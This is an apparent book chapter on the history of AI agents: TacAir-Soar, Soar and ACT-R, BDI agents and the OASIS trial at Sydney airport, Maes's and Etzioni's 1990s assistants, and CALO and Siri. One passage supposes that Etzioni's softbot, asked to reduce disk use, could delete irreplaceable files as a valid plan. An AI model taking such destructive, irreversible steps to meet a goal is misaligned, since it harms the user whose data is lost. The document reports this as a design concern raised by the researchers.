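In November 1994 TacAir-Soar took part in an exercise with about 2,000 units at 19 sites in the United States and Europe. It shot down some human pilots in simulators. It also lost aircraft to missile batteries its developers hadn't known about, and human pilots did things the developers hadn't expected.

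The much larger exercise was Synthetic Theater of War 1997, held that October. Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* that it ran for 48 continuous hours and that TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft. The schedule had 722 sorties, or single flights by one aircraft. By then the system could carry out most of the missions the US military flies with fixed-wing aircraft. Jones and colleagues describe the innovation as "primarily a matter of scale and integration." This seems right, because planning, reacting, communicating and following orders were all familiar abilities by 1997, but one system had to combine them for two days in an exercise the military was using for training.

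A smaller exercise the next year, RoadRunner 98, tested how well the simulated pilots worked alongside people. Over five days, TacAir-Soar flew more than 200 sorties, mainly to attack air defences and enemy airfields. It flew in groups with human trainees in F-16 simulators. During the first two days its aircraft shot down more enemy planes than the trainees did.

According to Nielsen and colleagues, however, the TacAir-Soar aircraft were too busy chasing enemy planes to carry out their main missions. If they failed to destroy the air defences, ground fire was likely to destroy the bombers that followed. By the end of the week the trainees had improved, and TacAir-Soar almost always reached its targets.

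A trainee who had lost contact with the flight leader joined a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and followed it until a controller stepped in. Nielsen and colleagues treat this as evidence that the program was hard to tell from a person, but the evidence is weak because the trainee was confused and could judge the program only by its flying. Nielsen worked for Soar Technology, a company founded to bring the system into military use, but he and his colleagues are fairly frank about its faults. They report, for instance, that observers at close range could see the aircraft correct their course jerkily.

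The Coyote 98 demonstration added speech. After five minutes' practice with its vocabulary, a human pilot could lead a TacAir-Soar wingman into combat, although the wingman could not understand arbitrary instructions. In one case the leader's commands were too imprecise and the wingman flew out of sight. When the leader then told it to turn, the wingman asked for an authentication code and stayed on course, which was the correct procedure for an unverified order.

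### A useful agent with handwritten knowledge

TacAir-Soar is better evidence of a pressure toward agents than Shakey, because it did a job that somebody needed done. The older software left many decisions to human controllers, and there weren't enough people for a battle of the planned size. An agent had a clear advantage over a tool that recommended manoeuvres to a pilot, because the tool would still have needed a pilot for each aircraft.

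However, the advantage came from the job. ARPA wanted replacements for people who fly aircraft, so any suitable system had to choose and carry out actions. R1 configured computers well without doing this, and Soar's history doesn't suggest that R1's owners would have gained much by giving it control of a factory.

Because the aircraft were simulated, the program didn't have to identify planes in camera images or cope with a broken sensor, and its mistakes did no physical damage. Air combat suited handwritten rules because pilots already have written doctrine, defined roles and a standard radio vocabulary. A Soar agent for another job could reuse the decision cycle but would need new rules. The 1997 exercise shows that a few general mechanisms could apply a large body of expert knowledge in real time, but it provides much less evidence about whether Soar could have acquired that knowledge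 by itself.

### Soar and ACT-R today

Soar is still in use as free, open-source software. In his 2022 introduction, Laird rated it on 15 abilities he considered important for human-level agents. He gave it a "yes" on eight, including real-time operation and reasoning about the past and future, and a "partial" on five, including language and learning from experience. It failed on two, common-sense knowledge and a sense of self. He wrote that after 40 years of work on Soar, something essential still seemed to be missing, and he suspected that even some of the "yes" ratings were generous. An agent that shows an ability on a few tasks may not have it in general.

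Some researchers now use language models to supply the knowledge that programmers used to write. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses them to turn plain-language descriptions into Soar rules. In *CogRec* (2025), a recommendation system, Soar queries a language model when it reaches an impasse, and chunking stores the answer as a rule. Instructo-Soar did something similar with a human instructor. Using a language model could make obtaining knowledge much less work, but a wrong answer could become a permanent rule.

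Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) says that ACT-R's primary purpose is to model human behaviour, whereas Soar's is to build AI agents. Each also has some use in the other's main field.

Soar and ACT-R have a lot in common, including working memory, if-then rules and a long-term store of facts. But ACT-R runs only one rule at a time, and its rules can test only a small, fixed set of buffers. Whether ACT-R can retrieve a fact, and how quickly, depends on the fact's activation, as *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) explains. Activation is higher for facts the model has used recently or often.

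These restrictions help if the aim is to reproduce the delays and errors of a person doing the same task. They are less desirable in a robot, and developers who use ACT-R for practical applications often add extra buffers. Soar puts no limit on working memory, which makes complex agents easier to build but human short-term memory harder to model.

An ACT-R model can have simulated eyes and hands and run a full agent loop while it performs a laboratory task. Psychologists mainly want to know whether its behaviour matches people's, so the agent is a means of testing a theory. The model doesn't have to be good at the task, and it would be a failure if it never made the mistakes people make.

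ACT-R shows that a cognitive architecture can last for decades without deployed agents as its main purpose. It's harder to say how typical this is. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, found more than 900 practical projects among 84 architectures, 49 of which were still active. But they had started with 195 architectures and kept only those with an implementation, several publications and at least one practical application, so the count leaves out architectures that were never applied.

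## Belief-desire-intention agents and the Sydney airport trial

Shakey's PLANEX kept a plan as long as some part of it could still succeed, whereas Soar can drop an operator as soon as another becomes preferable. In the 1980s, researchers at SRI and Stanford designed the **belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent** around the question of how long to stick to a decision. It stores its information about the world (beliefs), its goals (desires) and the actions it has committed to (intentions) separately.

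In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff explained the problem using air traffic. A system that schedules landings has to cope with wind that changes both while it is calculating and while the aircraft are flying. If the system used decision theory to choose the option with the best expected outcome, it would recalculate after every change, and the new schedule might be out of date before it was ready. A conventional program would keep following the original schedule even if a change had made it impossible. Rao and Georgeff wanted a system that stores its current choice and reconsiders it only when something important happens.

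### Bratman's theory of intention

The idea came from the Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman, who published a book on intention in 1987. A standard view in philosophy reduced intentions to desires and beliefs. On this view, someone who raises an arm to hail a cab wants a cab and believes that raising an arm will get one. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman starts instead with intentions about the future and asks why people bother with them. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to settle some things in advance. People also have to coordinate with each other and make their own plans fit together.

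Bratman's example is his own intention to fly home on Sunday evening. That intention means he has to work out how to get to the airport, and his other plans rule out some of the options. He can't take the afternoon limo because he is meeting a friend, so he only has to compare a cab with a bus. He doesn't reconsider the flight itself unless something relevant changes, and sometimes not even then.

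It can therefore be reasonable to carry out an intention that a person would have dropped on reconsidering it. Suppose someone on the way to the theatre learns of a string quartet concert that evening. They might prefer the concert if they thought it over, but the improvement might not be worth the time and the disruption to their other plans. Bratman thinks people rarely calculate this, since the calculation would also take time. They rely on habits, and a habit is reasonable if it serves their desires well enough in the long run.

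Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. A filter removes new options that conflict with the agent's existing plans. An override lets a conflicting option through if it meets certain conditions, and the agent then compares the option with its plan. They call an agent cautious when it reconsiders in this way and bold when it doesn't.

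Their example is an imaginary robot called Rosie, which sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer display. In one version, the only problem is the contrast setting. Caution is worthwhile here because adjusting the contrast is much cheaper than using a new tube. In another, repairing the old tube would be slightly better than replacing it, but working that out takes more time than it saves. An override sensitive enough to catch every problem like the contrast setting will sometimes make Rosie waste time in cases like the second.

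Bratman and colleagues left the conditions for an override open, and researchers still haven't settled them. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani argues that later proposals were either too specific to one task or needed too much computation. Cariani suggests that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is good enough by some measure that takes almost no computation to check.

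### The Procedural Reasoning System

Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed one of the first working BDI systems, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), at SRI, where two of Bratman's co-authors also worked. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) reports tests on SRI's robot Flakey in a space station scenario. The robot could start acting with only part of its plan worked out, and could change its goals as the situation changed. Georgeff also applied PRS to malfunctions in the space shuttle's reaction control system, such as leaks and faulty sensors. A successor, dMARS, followed in the 1990s, when Georgeff was at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne.

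PRS is a weaker case of agentization than Shakey or Soar. Bratman's theory was about people, and Georgeff and Lansky were already using PRS to control a robot in 1987. The main idea PRS took from earlier AI was the use of explicit plans, which SRI had used to control Shakey 15 years before.

STRIPS assembled its plans from single actions, whereas PRS chooses among plans that programmers write in advance. *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) describes one such plan, called Verify Aircraft Progress. An aircraft's arrival at a checkpoint triggers the plan, which applies only if PRS has stored an expected arrival time and a limit on the acceptable error. PRS then subtracts the expected time from the actual time. If the difference is within the limit, the plan ends; otherwise, PRS has to construct a new plan for the aircraft.

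The main loop that Rao and Georgeff describe would handle such an event roughly like this:

| Step | What the interpreter does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generate options | Reads the queue of events and lists the plans that apply | An aircraft has reached a checkpoint, so Verify Aircraft Progress applies |
| Deliberate | Selects some of the options | Selects this plan |
| Update intentions | Adds the selected plans to the intentions | Adds the plan to those already in progress |
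| Execute | Carries out an action if an intention has one ready | Calculates how late the aircraft is |
| Get new events | Adds outside events to the queue | Adds a new wind report |
| Drop successes | Removes desires and intentions that it has achieved | Ends the check if the aircraft is on time |
| Drop impossibilities | Removes desires and intentions that it can no longer achieve | Gives up a landing time that the aircraft can't meet |

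The loop then starts again. If no new event makes another plan relevant, PRS carries on with its existing intentions, which is the default in Bratman's theory. But programmers can also use PRS to build agents that don't follow that theory, as Martha Pollack, one of Bratman's co-authors, points out in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a panel discussion by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues.

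### Three kinds of commitment

Rao and Georgeff classify agents by what makes them give up an intention:

- A **blindly committed** agent rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with the intention.
- A **single-minded** agent accepts new beliefs and drops the intention if they require it.
- An **open-minded** agent drops the intention if either new beliefs or new desires require it.

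Suppose an agent has committed itself to getting an aircraft onto the runway at 01:03, and the aircraft passes a radio beacon late. The three kinds of agent would react as follows:

| Situation | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is one minute late but can make up the time | Keeps 01:03 | Keeps 01:03 and has the aircraft speed up | Keeps 01:03 and has the aircraft speed up |
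| The aircraft is so late that it can't land at 01:03 at any speed | Keeps 01:03 | Drops 01:03 and asks for a new time | Drops 01:03 and asks for a new time |
| The aircraft can make up the time, but the agent's desires now favour giving 01:03 to another aircraft with a medical emergency | Keeps 01:03 | Keeps 01:03 | Drops 01:03 |

Blind commitment looks foolish here, but single-minded and open-minded commitment also have drawbacks. An open-minded agent must keep checking whether its desires have changed, and each change can disrupt the plans of other agents that rely on it. Rao and Georgeff let the developer choose among the three kinds rather than recommending one for every job.

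### Experiments with bold and cautious robots

In 1991, David Kinny and Georgeff tested how much an agent benefits from committing to its plans. Their simulated robot moved around a grid collecting points, which appeared, disappeared and changed in value. They varied the speed of these changes and measured how efficiently the robot collected points. They compared a cautious robot, which made a new plan after every change, as decision theory prescribes, with a bold one that replanned only at crucial moments.

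The experiments generally favoured commitment, but not unlimited commitment. In a panel discussion with colleagues, Georgeff adds that a robot that never replanned would do better than the cautious one when the grid changed slowly, but would rapidly become worse as the changes sped up.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a more complicated version of the same test world, called Tileworld. Her agent carried tiles to holes, avoided obstacles and had to keep itself fuelled. It could score more by matching the shapes of tiles and holes, so it had more to deliberate about. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The least committed agent stopped to weigh every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered anything before finishing its current plan.

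The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change. The difference was not enormous, but it was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest of the 11 rates. Commitment helped most at intermediate rates. In a slow world, the agent has few new options and plenty of time to consider them. In a very fast world, it can complete only a few tasks, so ignoring a good opportunity lowers its score more. Beyond a certain point, extra commitment made no difference.

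These results support Bratman's claim that an agent can do better by not reconsidering its plans, at least when its thinking is slow compared with the changes around it. Pollack and Marc Ringuette, who introduced Tileworld, acknowledged that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is very simple. The experiments compared agents only with other agents, so they can't show whether an agent is better than a tool.

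### OASIS at Sydney airport

At Sydney airport, a controller called the Flow Director arranged arriving aircraft into a landing order. In good weather, up to 60 aircraft an hour could land on two intersecting runways, but the limit was as low as 12 with some other runway combinations. The Flow Director estimated when each aircraft could land, assigned it a time and asked the pilot to change speed or route, or to circle. If an aircraft fell behind, the Flow Director had to give new instructions or revise the order.

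OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling) was meant to help with this work. Ljungberg and Lucas describe a system built with PRS in which every arriving aircraft had its own agent. The aircraft agent predicted the landing time, compared the aircraft's progress with the prediction and planned how to meet the assigned time. Five other agents dealt with the airport as a whole:

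- The **sequencer** chose the landing order.
- The **wind model** combined observations from the aircraft agents to predict the wind.
- The **trajectory checker** made sure that proposed instructions would not bring aircraft too close together.
- The **coordinator** managed the other agents' tasks.
- The **user interface** handled all communication with the Flow Director.

The sequencer searched for the order with the least delay, using a method based on A*, the algorithm that Shakey's developers had invented to find routes. If OASIS needed an answer before the search finished, the sequencer returned the best order it had found and put any remaining aircraft at the end.

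Ljungberg and Lucas work through an example with three similar airliners, S1, N and S2, and one runway. The aircraft have to land at least three minutes apart, but they are on course to land only one minute apart:

| Aircraft | Expected landing | Assigned landing | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 01:01 | 01:00 | Speed up to 320 knots |
| N | 01:02 | 01:03 | Slow down to 280 knots, or fly 7.5 nautical miles further |
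| S2 | 01:03 | 01:06 | Slow down to 260 knots, or fly 23 nautical miles further |

This order delays N by one minute and S2 by three, for a total of four. If S1 kept its original time, the others would have to land at 01:04 and 01:07, and the total delay would be six minutes.

Suppose the Flow Director chooses the speed changes, and N then reaches a radio beacon one minute late. N's agent suggests returning to the normal 300 knots, which still gets N to the runway at 01:03. If N were too late to land at 01:03, its agent would ask the sequencer for a new landing time, and S2 would have to land later too.

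Rao and Georgeff described the sequencer as single-minded. It kept an order until all the aircraft had landed or it concluded that the next one could not meet its landing time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still land on schedule, it did not recalculate. OASIS was also supposed to respond to emergencies and other changes in what its users wanted, so it presumably wasn't single-minded in every situation.

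By 1992 OASIS could handle a realistic simulated peak of 65 aircraft arriving over three and a half hours. In 1995 it ran on live radar data at the airport, with up to 70 or 80 agents operating at once, in what Rao and Georgeff call "parallel evaluation trials". *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, a promotional description, says the prototype successfully completed operational tests that April and the system can handle more than 100 aircraft agents. It also announces a commercial version, HORIZON, for late 1997. It gives no figures for how much delay OASIS saved, how accurate its predictions were or how often controllers took its advice. The trial is evidence that a large group of BDI agents could keep up with real traffic, but not that landings improved.

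OASIS was built from agents, but it served as a tool. The Flow Director selected from its suggestions or gave other instructions, and the pilots flew the aircraft. Rao and Georgeff write that the aircraft agents were "responsible for flying the aircraft", which is misleading because the agents had no access to the controls. The agents repeatedly observed the traffic and adjusted their suggestions, but these affected the traffic only if people carried them out.

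It isn't clear that the system had to be built from agents internally, either. A conventional program called COMPAS had been in use at Frankfurt since 1989, and another, MAESTRO, was in use at Orly, near Paris. NASA was developing a third, CTAS, for the United States. Ljungberg and Lucas point out that COMPAS and MAESTRO considered only one runway, and that COMPAS neither monitored the aircraft's progress nor suggested detailed instructions. But MAESTRO did monitor progress, so monitoring didn't require BDI agents. Their better argument is that if one aircraft's agent failed, the rest could keep working. This is plausible, but they report no test of it.

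### Too many attitudes and too much logic

Rao and Georgeff respond to critics who questioned BDI research's choice of beliefs, desires and intentions. Decision theorists and planning researchers doubted that an agent needed all three, while sociologists and researchers on distributed AI doubted that three were enough. Rao and Georgeff argue only that all three are necessary in domains like air traffic. The system needs beliefs because it can't observe everything it needs to know at once, for example the wind across a whole region. It needs desires because it has several objectives, which may conflict. It needs intentions because choosing again at every step would take too much computing time.

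This is convincing if an intention is just a stored plan that the system doesn't constantly reconsider, but PLANEX had already met that modest requirement. In a panel discussion with colleagues, Georgeff said that a belief may simply be the value of a variable, and an intention a running process that can be interrupted. Milind Tambe, a Soar researcher on the panel, matched intentions to Soar's selected operators, beliefs to its current state and desires to its goals. Soar's developers had drawn more on psychology than on philosophy, so agents may well need these three functions, whatever they are called.

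The other criticism was that BDI researchers' formal logics were impractical. These logics describe an agent's attitudes in terms of possible worlds. For one aircraft, each possible wind speed might give a different world, and each world branches into the paths the aircraft could fly. These worlds represent the agent's beliefs. Removing the branches that miss the desired landing time leaves its desires. Keeping only the best remaining branches, such as those that use the least fuel, leaves its intentions. Many system builders saw little use for such logics, because the logics lacked complete sets of axioms and computers could not reason with them efficiently.

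Rao and Georgeff agree that a theorem prover would be unsuitable for running an agent, because there is no limit on how long a proof might take. PRS stores only simple facts about the present, without "if" or "or" statements, and its handwritten plans represent the options. In OASIS, these plans covered only the most fuel-efficient paths. This shows BDI agents can be practical, but mainly by leaving most of the logic out of the running program. The logic could still help developers specify an agent and check its behaviour in advance. Rao and Georgeff had shown how to verify some behaviours this way, but they don't report doing so for OASIS.

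### BDI after OASIS

Developers also used PRS and dMARS to manage telecommunications networks and business processes, and to simulate air combat, for which others used Soar. Rao and Georgeff estimated that replacing FORTRAN rules with plans in an air combat simulation cut the time needed to change the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day. They were assessing their own method, but such a large saving would be a good reason to use BDI even where nobody wanted more autonomy.

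In the late 1990s, the introduction to a panel discussion by Georgeff and colleagues suggested that the model was becoming dated and was poorly suited to systems that learn. Pollack replied that nothing in Bratman's theory prevents an agent from learning. This is true of the theory, but PRS relied on people to write its plans. Some BDI ideas also spread to other architectures. STEAM, Tambe's system for teamwork among Soar agents, drew on research into joint intentions.

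BDI also survives as a way of programming. Rao developed the language AgentSpeak from systems like PRS, and programmers still use a version of it in Jason, a platform for building groups of agents. They write the beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with language-model agents, whose behaviour depends largely on what the model learned in training. A programmer can add a fact to an explicit store of beliefs and expect it to stay there. A language model can use a new fact from its prompt, but this doesn't change the model, so the next user won't benefit from it.

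*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys systems in which machine learning performs some of a BDI agent's functions, such as interpreting sensor data that would be hard to handle with symbols, or helping to manage beliefs, goals and intentions. Combining the two could reduce the hand-coding that limited PRS, while the BDI structure would keep a record of what the agent was trying to do. However, a language model could also add a false belief, and a single-minded agent might then drop an intention it should have kept.

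Agiollo and Omicini say that researchers propose dozens of these hybrids every year, but they worry about what they call eliminativism, in which developers of language-model agents ignore concepts such as belief and intention. Others accuse these developers of reinventing older work. The survey makes it hard to tell how far BDI has spread, because it also includes systems that never mention BDI if their parts roughly correspond to it. For example, a language-model agent's written description of its surroundings can count as a set of beliefs. This is a reasonable way to compare designs, but it doesn't show that the designers got the idea from Bratman or PRS.

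## Software assistants of the 1990s and their path to Siri

TacAir-Soar and OASIS did specialised work for the military and an airport. In the early 1990s other researchers began building agents for anyone with a computer, which were supposed to sort e-mail, arrange meetings, find things on the internet and, a little later, shop. In *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* (1999), Nwana and Ndumu recall that "agent" became a buzzword in the computing press around 1994. They think this was connected to the World Wide Web taking off at the same time.

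In the 1990s, Pattie Maes's group at MIT designed an agent that learned what to do by watching its user, while Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld at the University of Washington designed one that used a planner to work out what to do.

### Maes's assistants

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two software agents, one that handles email and one that manages a calendar. At the time, such programs usually got their knowledge in one of two ways. Users could write rules, but they had to notice when a rule would help and keep it up to date. Or an engineer could supply the knowledge, which took a huge amount of work and did not account for differences between users. Maes and Kozierok wanted the agent to learn each user's habits by itself. They expected this to work only if the habits were repetitive and varied from person to person.

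Their method, memory-based learning, predicts what to do in a new situation from similar ones in the past. Whenever the user does something, the agent stores the action with a description of the situation, which for an e-mail includes the sender, the recipients and the words in the subject line. When a new message arrives, the agent calculates its distance from each stored one, giving more weight to features that have predicted the user's actions well. It then takes the closest few, for example five, and counts each as a vote for the action the user took on that message, weighted by 1 divided by its distance.

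Suppose the user saved three of the five closest messages in a folder and deleted the other two:

| Action | Distances | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Save in folder | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | 5 + 2.5 + 2 = 9.5 |
| Delete | 0.8, 1.0 | 1.25 + 1 = 2.25 |

The agent predicts that the user will save the new message. It also calculates how confident it should be:

*confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × n/N*

Here *d₁* is the distance to the closest message with the predicted action, and *n₁* is the number of messages with that action. *d₂* and *n₂* are the corresponding values for the other actions. *N* is the number of messages consulted, and *n* is how many of them are close enough to count. If all five count, the confidence is (1 − (0.2/3) / (0.8/2)) × 5/5, or about 0.83.

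The user sets two thresholds for each kind of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and can later report what it did. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it would suggest saving this message. A careful user might set a higher do-it threshold for deleting, which is harder to undo.

The same program therefore changes from a tool to an agent when its confidence passes the do-it threshold. Maes and Kozierok thought people would trust an agent more if it took over gradually. The agent could also explain a suggestion by pointing to similar cases in which the user had done the same thing.

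Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar agents on several months' worth of meeting problems. The agents learned to make mostly correct predictions, and had low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. But the users were simulated, and Maes and Kozierok expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the learning. Correct predictions also don't necessarily save much work. Researchers working on CAP, a similar calendar assistant, wrote in 1994 that nobody had yet shown it could significantly reduce a user's workload. Five years later, Nwana and Ndumu thought this was still an open question.

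### Etzioni's softbot

*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a "softbot", short for software robot, which resembled Shakey but had internet commands in place of wheels and a camera. A person stated a goal by filling in a form, and the softbot worked out which commands would achieve it. Each command had a description of what it required and what it would do, much like a STRIPS operator.

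For example, the softbot could look for the e-mail address of a researcher called David McAllester like this:

1. A directory service called netfind can supply addresses, but it needs the person's institution or city.
2. The softbot doesn't know either, so finding the institution becomes a subgoal.
3. It searches databases of publications for a technical report by McAllester, which names the institution.
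4. It gives the name and institution to netfind.

Shakey's planner started with a nearly complete model of seven rooms. No program could have such a model of the internet, so the softbot alternated between planning and gathering information. It also had to keep track of where its information was complete. If a user asked it to send the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University, there might be other Mitchells there besides the one in its records. It ran a command that listed all of them, asked the user to choose if there were several, and recorded that the list was complete. If the user left out the university, asking the user for more information was better because searching the whole internet for Mitchells would be impractical.

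A year later, Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, reported that the softbot could monitor events, find people and convert documents, but they gave no success rate. The softbot needed extensive handwritten rules to guide its planning, and it rarely ran for more than a few days before someone had to reboot it.

Etzioni and Weld also worried about the softbot's ability to plan. If a user asked it to reduce disk use below 90%, a valid plan might delete irreplaceable files. They proposed that a softbot should refuse to make destructive changes and tidy up after itself, but they had not yet implemented this in 1994.

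### Shneiderman and Maes in 1997

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, doubted that people wanted agents. In 1982 he had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which users act by pointing at things on the screen, see the result immediately and can undo it. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records their debates about the two approaches at two conferences.

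Shneiderman argued that people should be able to predict what a system will do, because otherwise they cannot take responsibility for the result. One example was FilmFinder, which showed 1,500 films as dots arranged by year and popularity. Users narrowed the selection with sliders, and the display responded within a tenth of a second. In a similar display of 4,700 young offenders' cases, some odd lines of dots looked like a bug but turned out to be groups of people arrested for drug possession on the same day. Shneiderman thought it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a display.

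Maes replied that computers had changed. Twenty years earlier, a computer contained only what its user had put there. Now it gave access to a huge, disorganised network that changed constantly, and many of its users had no training. Overloaded people delegate, sometimes even when they have a better interface. Maes said she would want someone else to repair her car engine even if she had a perfect interface for doing it herself. One of the MIT agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. A user could tell it to sell a CD within two months, asking $12 at first and accepting no less than $9.

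Both sides made concessions. Maes said that agents needed a good ordinary interface as well, that users should be able to bypass them, and that the MIT group had concentrated on tasks where mistakes do little harm. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table", like the systems that adjust a car's engine, if the driver could still predict what the car would do. He pointed out that Firefly, a company Maes had co-founded to recommend music and films, had once been called Agents, Inc. but no longer used the word "agent" on its website. Maes answered that Firefly still used an agent to track users' preferences. By the definition used here, Firefly was mostly a tool, since its users decided what to do with the recommendations.

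Maes thought she and Shneiderman still disagreed because they were studying different problems. Shneiderman's users were mostly professionals with well-organised data, while hers were occasional users of the web. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) later described LookOut, a Microsoft meeting scheduler that combined automation with direct manipulation.

### Web search as the simpler answer

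Most people came to handle the web's disorder by typing a few words into a search engine. Etzioni and Weld had not expected this to be enough. In 1995 they complained that irrelevant results multiplied as the web grew, and that keywords would make it difficult to find something like the weather forecast for Boston. In *Moving Up the Information Food Chain*, Etzioni (1997) compared search engines to herbivores grazing on web pages, and softbots to carnivores that would feed on the search engines. He expected softbots to become increasingly critical as the web grew.

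But search engines improved. Google, founded in 1998, ranked pages partly by the links from other pages, so it could often put a useful page near the top without any information about the user. A search engine only has to find an airline's page, whereas an agent that books a flight has to work with the airline's system and get the details right. A user who sees that the first search result is wrong can also try the second.

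Even the most popular softbot was a search tool. In 1995 Erik Selberg, one of Etzioni's students, proposed a simple softbot that would send a query to several search engines at once. The program, MetaCrawler, combined the results and left any further work to the user. Etzioni said in *VIP Q&A with Oren Etzioni* (Elad, 2001) that it grew to handle millions of queries a day.

*A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web* (Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld, 1997) describes ShopBot, a program that learned to use unfamiliar online shops. It first searched a shop for a product that didn't exist, to see what a failed search looked like. It then searched for popular products and looked for a repeated format in the results. In preliminary studies, ShopBot helped people find lower prices in much less time. However, it only listed the offers, and the customer still had to choose one and buy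 it.

These outcomes support Shneiderman on what people would see and Maes on how much they would have to delegate. Chatty characters did badly. Microsoft's Bob, which presented the computer as a house with cartoon helpers, had failed by the time of the debate, and many people hated the paper clip that later offered help in Microsoft Office. But few people search the web by using sliders to filter thousands of dots, and learning algorithms now choose much of what people read and watch. Spam filters move messages without the user's approval, much as Maes's mail agent did when its confidence was above the do-it threshold. They work partly because users can recover a misfiled message from the spam folder. Shneiderman's compromise, with adaptive software beneath a predictable interface, describes these outcomes better than either side's opening position.

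### The 1999 assessments

In 1999 *The Knowledge Engineering Review* published an issue on the state of agent research. In their editorial, *Perspectives on Intelligent Agents Research ... One Year Later*, Parsons and Howe (1999) note that all three papers on the field as a whole were somewhat pessimistic. The editors had wanted provocative contributions, which may explain some of the tone. But the most pessimistic paper came from Nwana and Ndumu, who built agents at British Telecom.

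They imagine an agent that arranges a trip from a town near London to the American East Coast by dealing with the software of airlines, hotels and taxi firms. It would have to solve six problems:

| Problem | Example | Progress by 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Information discovery | Finding companies that offer flights | Developers did most of this by hand |
| Communication | Sending a request that another system can interpret | Proposed standard languages were still ambiguous |
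| Ontology, or shared definitions | Agreeing on what the "first leg" of a trip is | Researchers had largely ignored this |
| Legacy software | Getting data out of an old reservation system | There were few attempts to automate the work |
| Reasoning and coordination | Booking the flight before the taxi | Good, but mostly with methods from before 1994 |
| Monitoring | Noticing a strike and changing the plan | Each application needed its own solution |

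Nwana and Ndumu are just as critical of the assistants people had built. In a 1995 *Wired* interview archived by Elon University, Maes expected the mail agent to become a product within about two years. Maes had also promised agents that would watch what a user did in any program and suggest better ways to work. Nwana and Ndumu write that by 1999 researchers had quietly replaced this promise with a weaker one, in which a program uses a profile of someone's tastes to recommend films or books. They suggest this happened because modeling the user may not be worth the trouble for a mundane task, and an agent can't help much with a complex task without a deep understanding of both the user and the task.

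They thought the softbot was arguably still the state of the art in information agents five years after its publication. Start-ups such as Firefly were losing money, and many products were "no more than meta-search engines." Hardly any working systems of cooperating agents existed, and even the OASIS experiment at Sydney airport had ended, partly because of older software and politics.

Nwana and Ndumu mainly blamed researchers, who preferred elegant logics to the drudgery of making real systems work together. Luck, in *From Definition to Deployment*, also found a gap between theory and practice, but saw some work that might close it. Wooldridge (1999), in *Diversity and agent technology*, was more worried that people were calling unrelated work "agents", presumably because this helped them get papers and grants accepted. A colleague had joked to him that only "snake oil salesmen" were making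 money from the technology.

Wooldridge's complaint supports the idea that some of the repeated turn to agents is only a change in wording. But researchers' priorities seem to be only part of the explanation. The software travel agent needed airlines and hotels to agree on definitions and open their systems, and no laboratory could make them do that. Search engines spread without that kind of cooperation.

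### From CALO to Siri

DARPA tried again in 2003 with a programme called Personalized Assistant that Learns. It paid SRI, where Shakey (also funded by DARPA) and PRS had been developed, to lead a project called CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. Several hundred people at more than 20 institutions worked on it. CALO was supposed to organise its user's e-mail and documents, schedule meetings, keep track of tasks and learn to do these things better. The part that carried out tasks used SPARK, a BDI system from SRI that broadly followed the design of PRS.

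SRI founded a separate company, Siri, in 2007 to bring an assistant to the public. Its co-founder Adam Cheyer had worked on CALO and, in 1994, co-written one of the papers from which Etzioni and Weld took their list of an agent's desirable qualities. Siri released an iPhone app in February 2010 and promoted it as a "do engine" rather than a search engine. The app turned speech into text, identified the task and looked for the details it needed, such as the place, time and number of people for a restaurant booking. It asked for anything missing and then used an outside service such as OpenTable.

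Apple bought the company two months later and built Siri into the iPhone 4S in 2011. Apple's version could make calls, send messages, set reminders and answer questions, but at first it lacked most of the original app's booking services. People came to use it mainly for short commands and simple questions.

Several of the problems from 1999 help explain this. Each outside service needed its own connection and a model of what its terms meant. Apple didn't open Siri to other developers until 2016, and then only for a few kinds of task, such as sending messages, making payments and booking rides. Errors also accumulate over a long task. An assistant that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete only about 59% of five-step tasks without a mistake. A voice assistant also has no menu that shows what it can do, which Shneiderman would have called a lack of predictability, so people who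 have had a few failures tend to stick to requests they know will work.

A timer, by contrast, is quick to ask for, easy to check and useful to someone whose hands are covered in dough. In *Intelligent Software*, Maes (1995) had predicted that people would speak to agents rather than use a keyboard and mouse. In the 1997 debate, however, both Maes and Shneiderman expected speech to be useful mainly when a person's hands were busy, which was closer to what happened.

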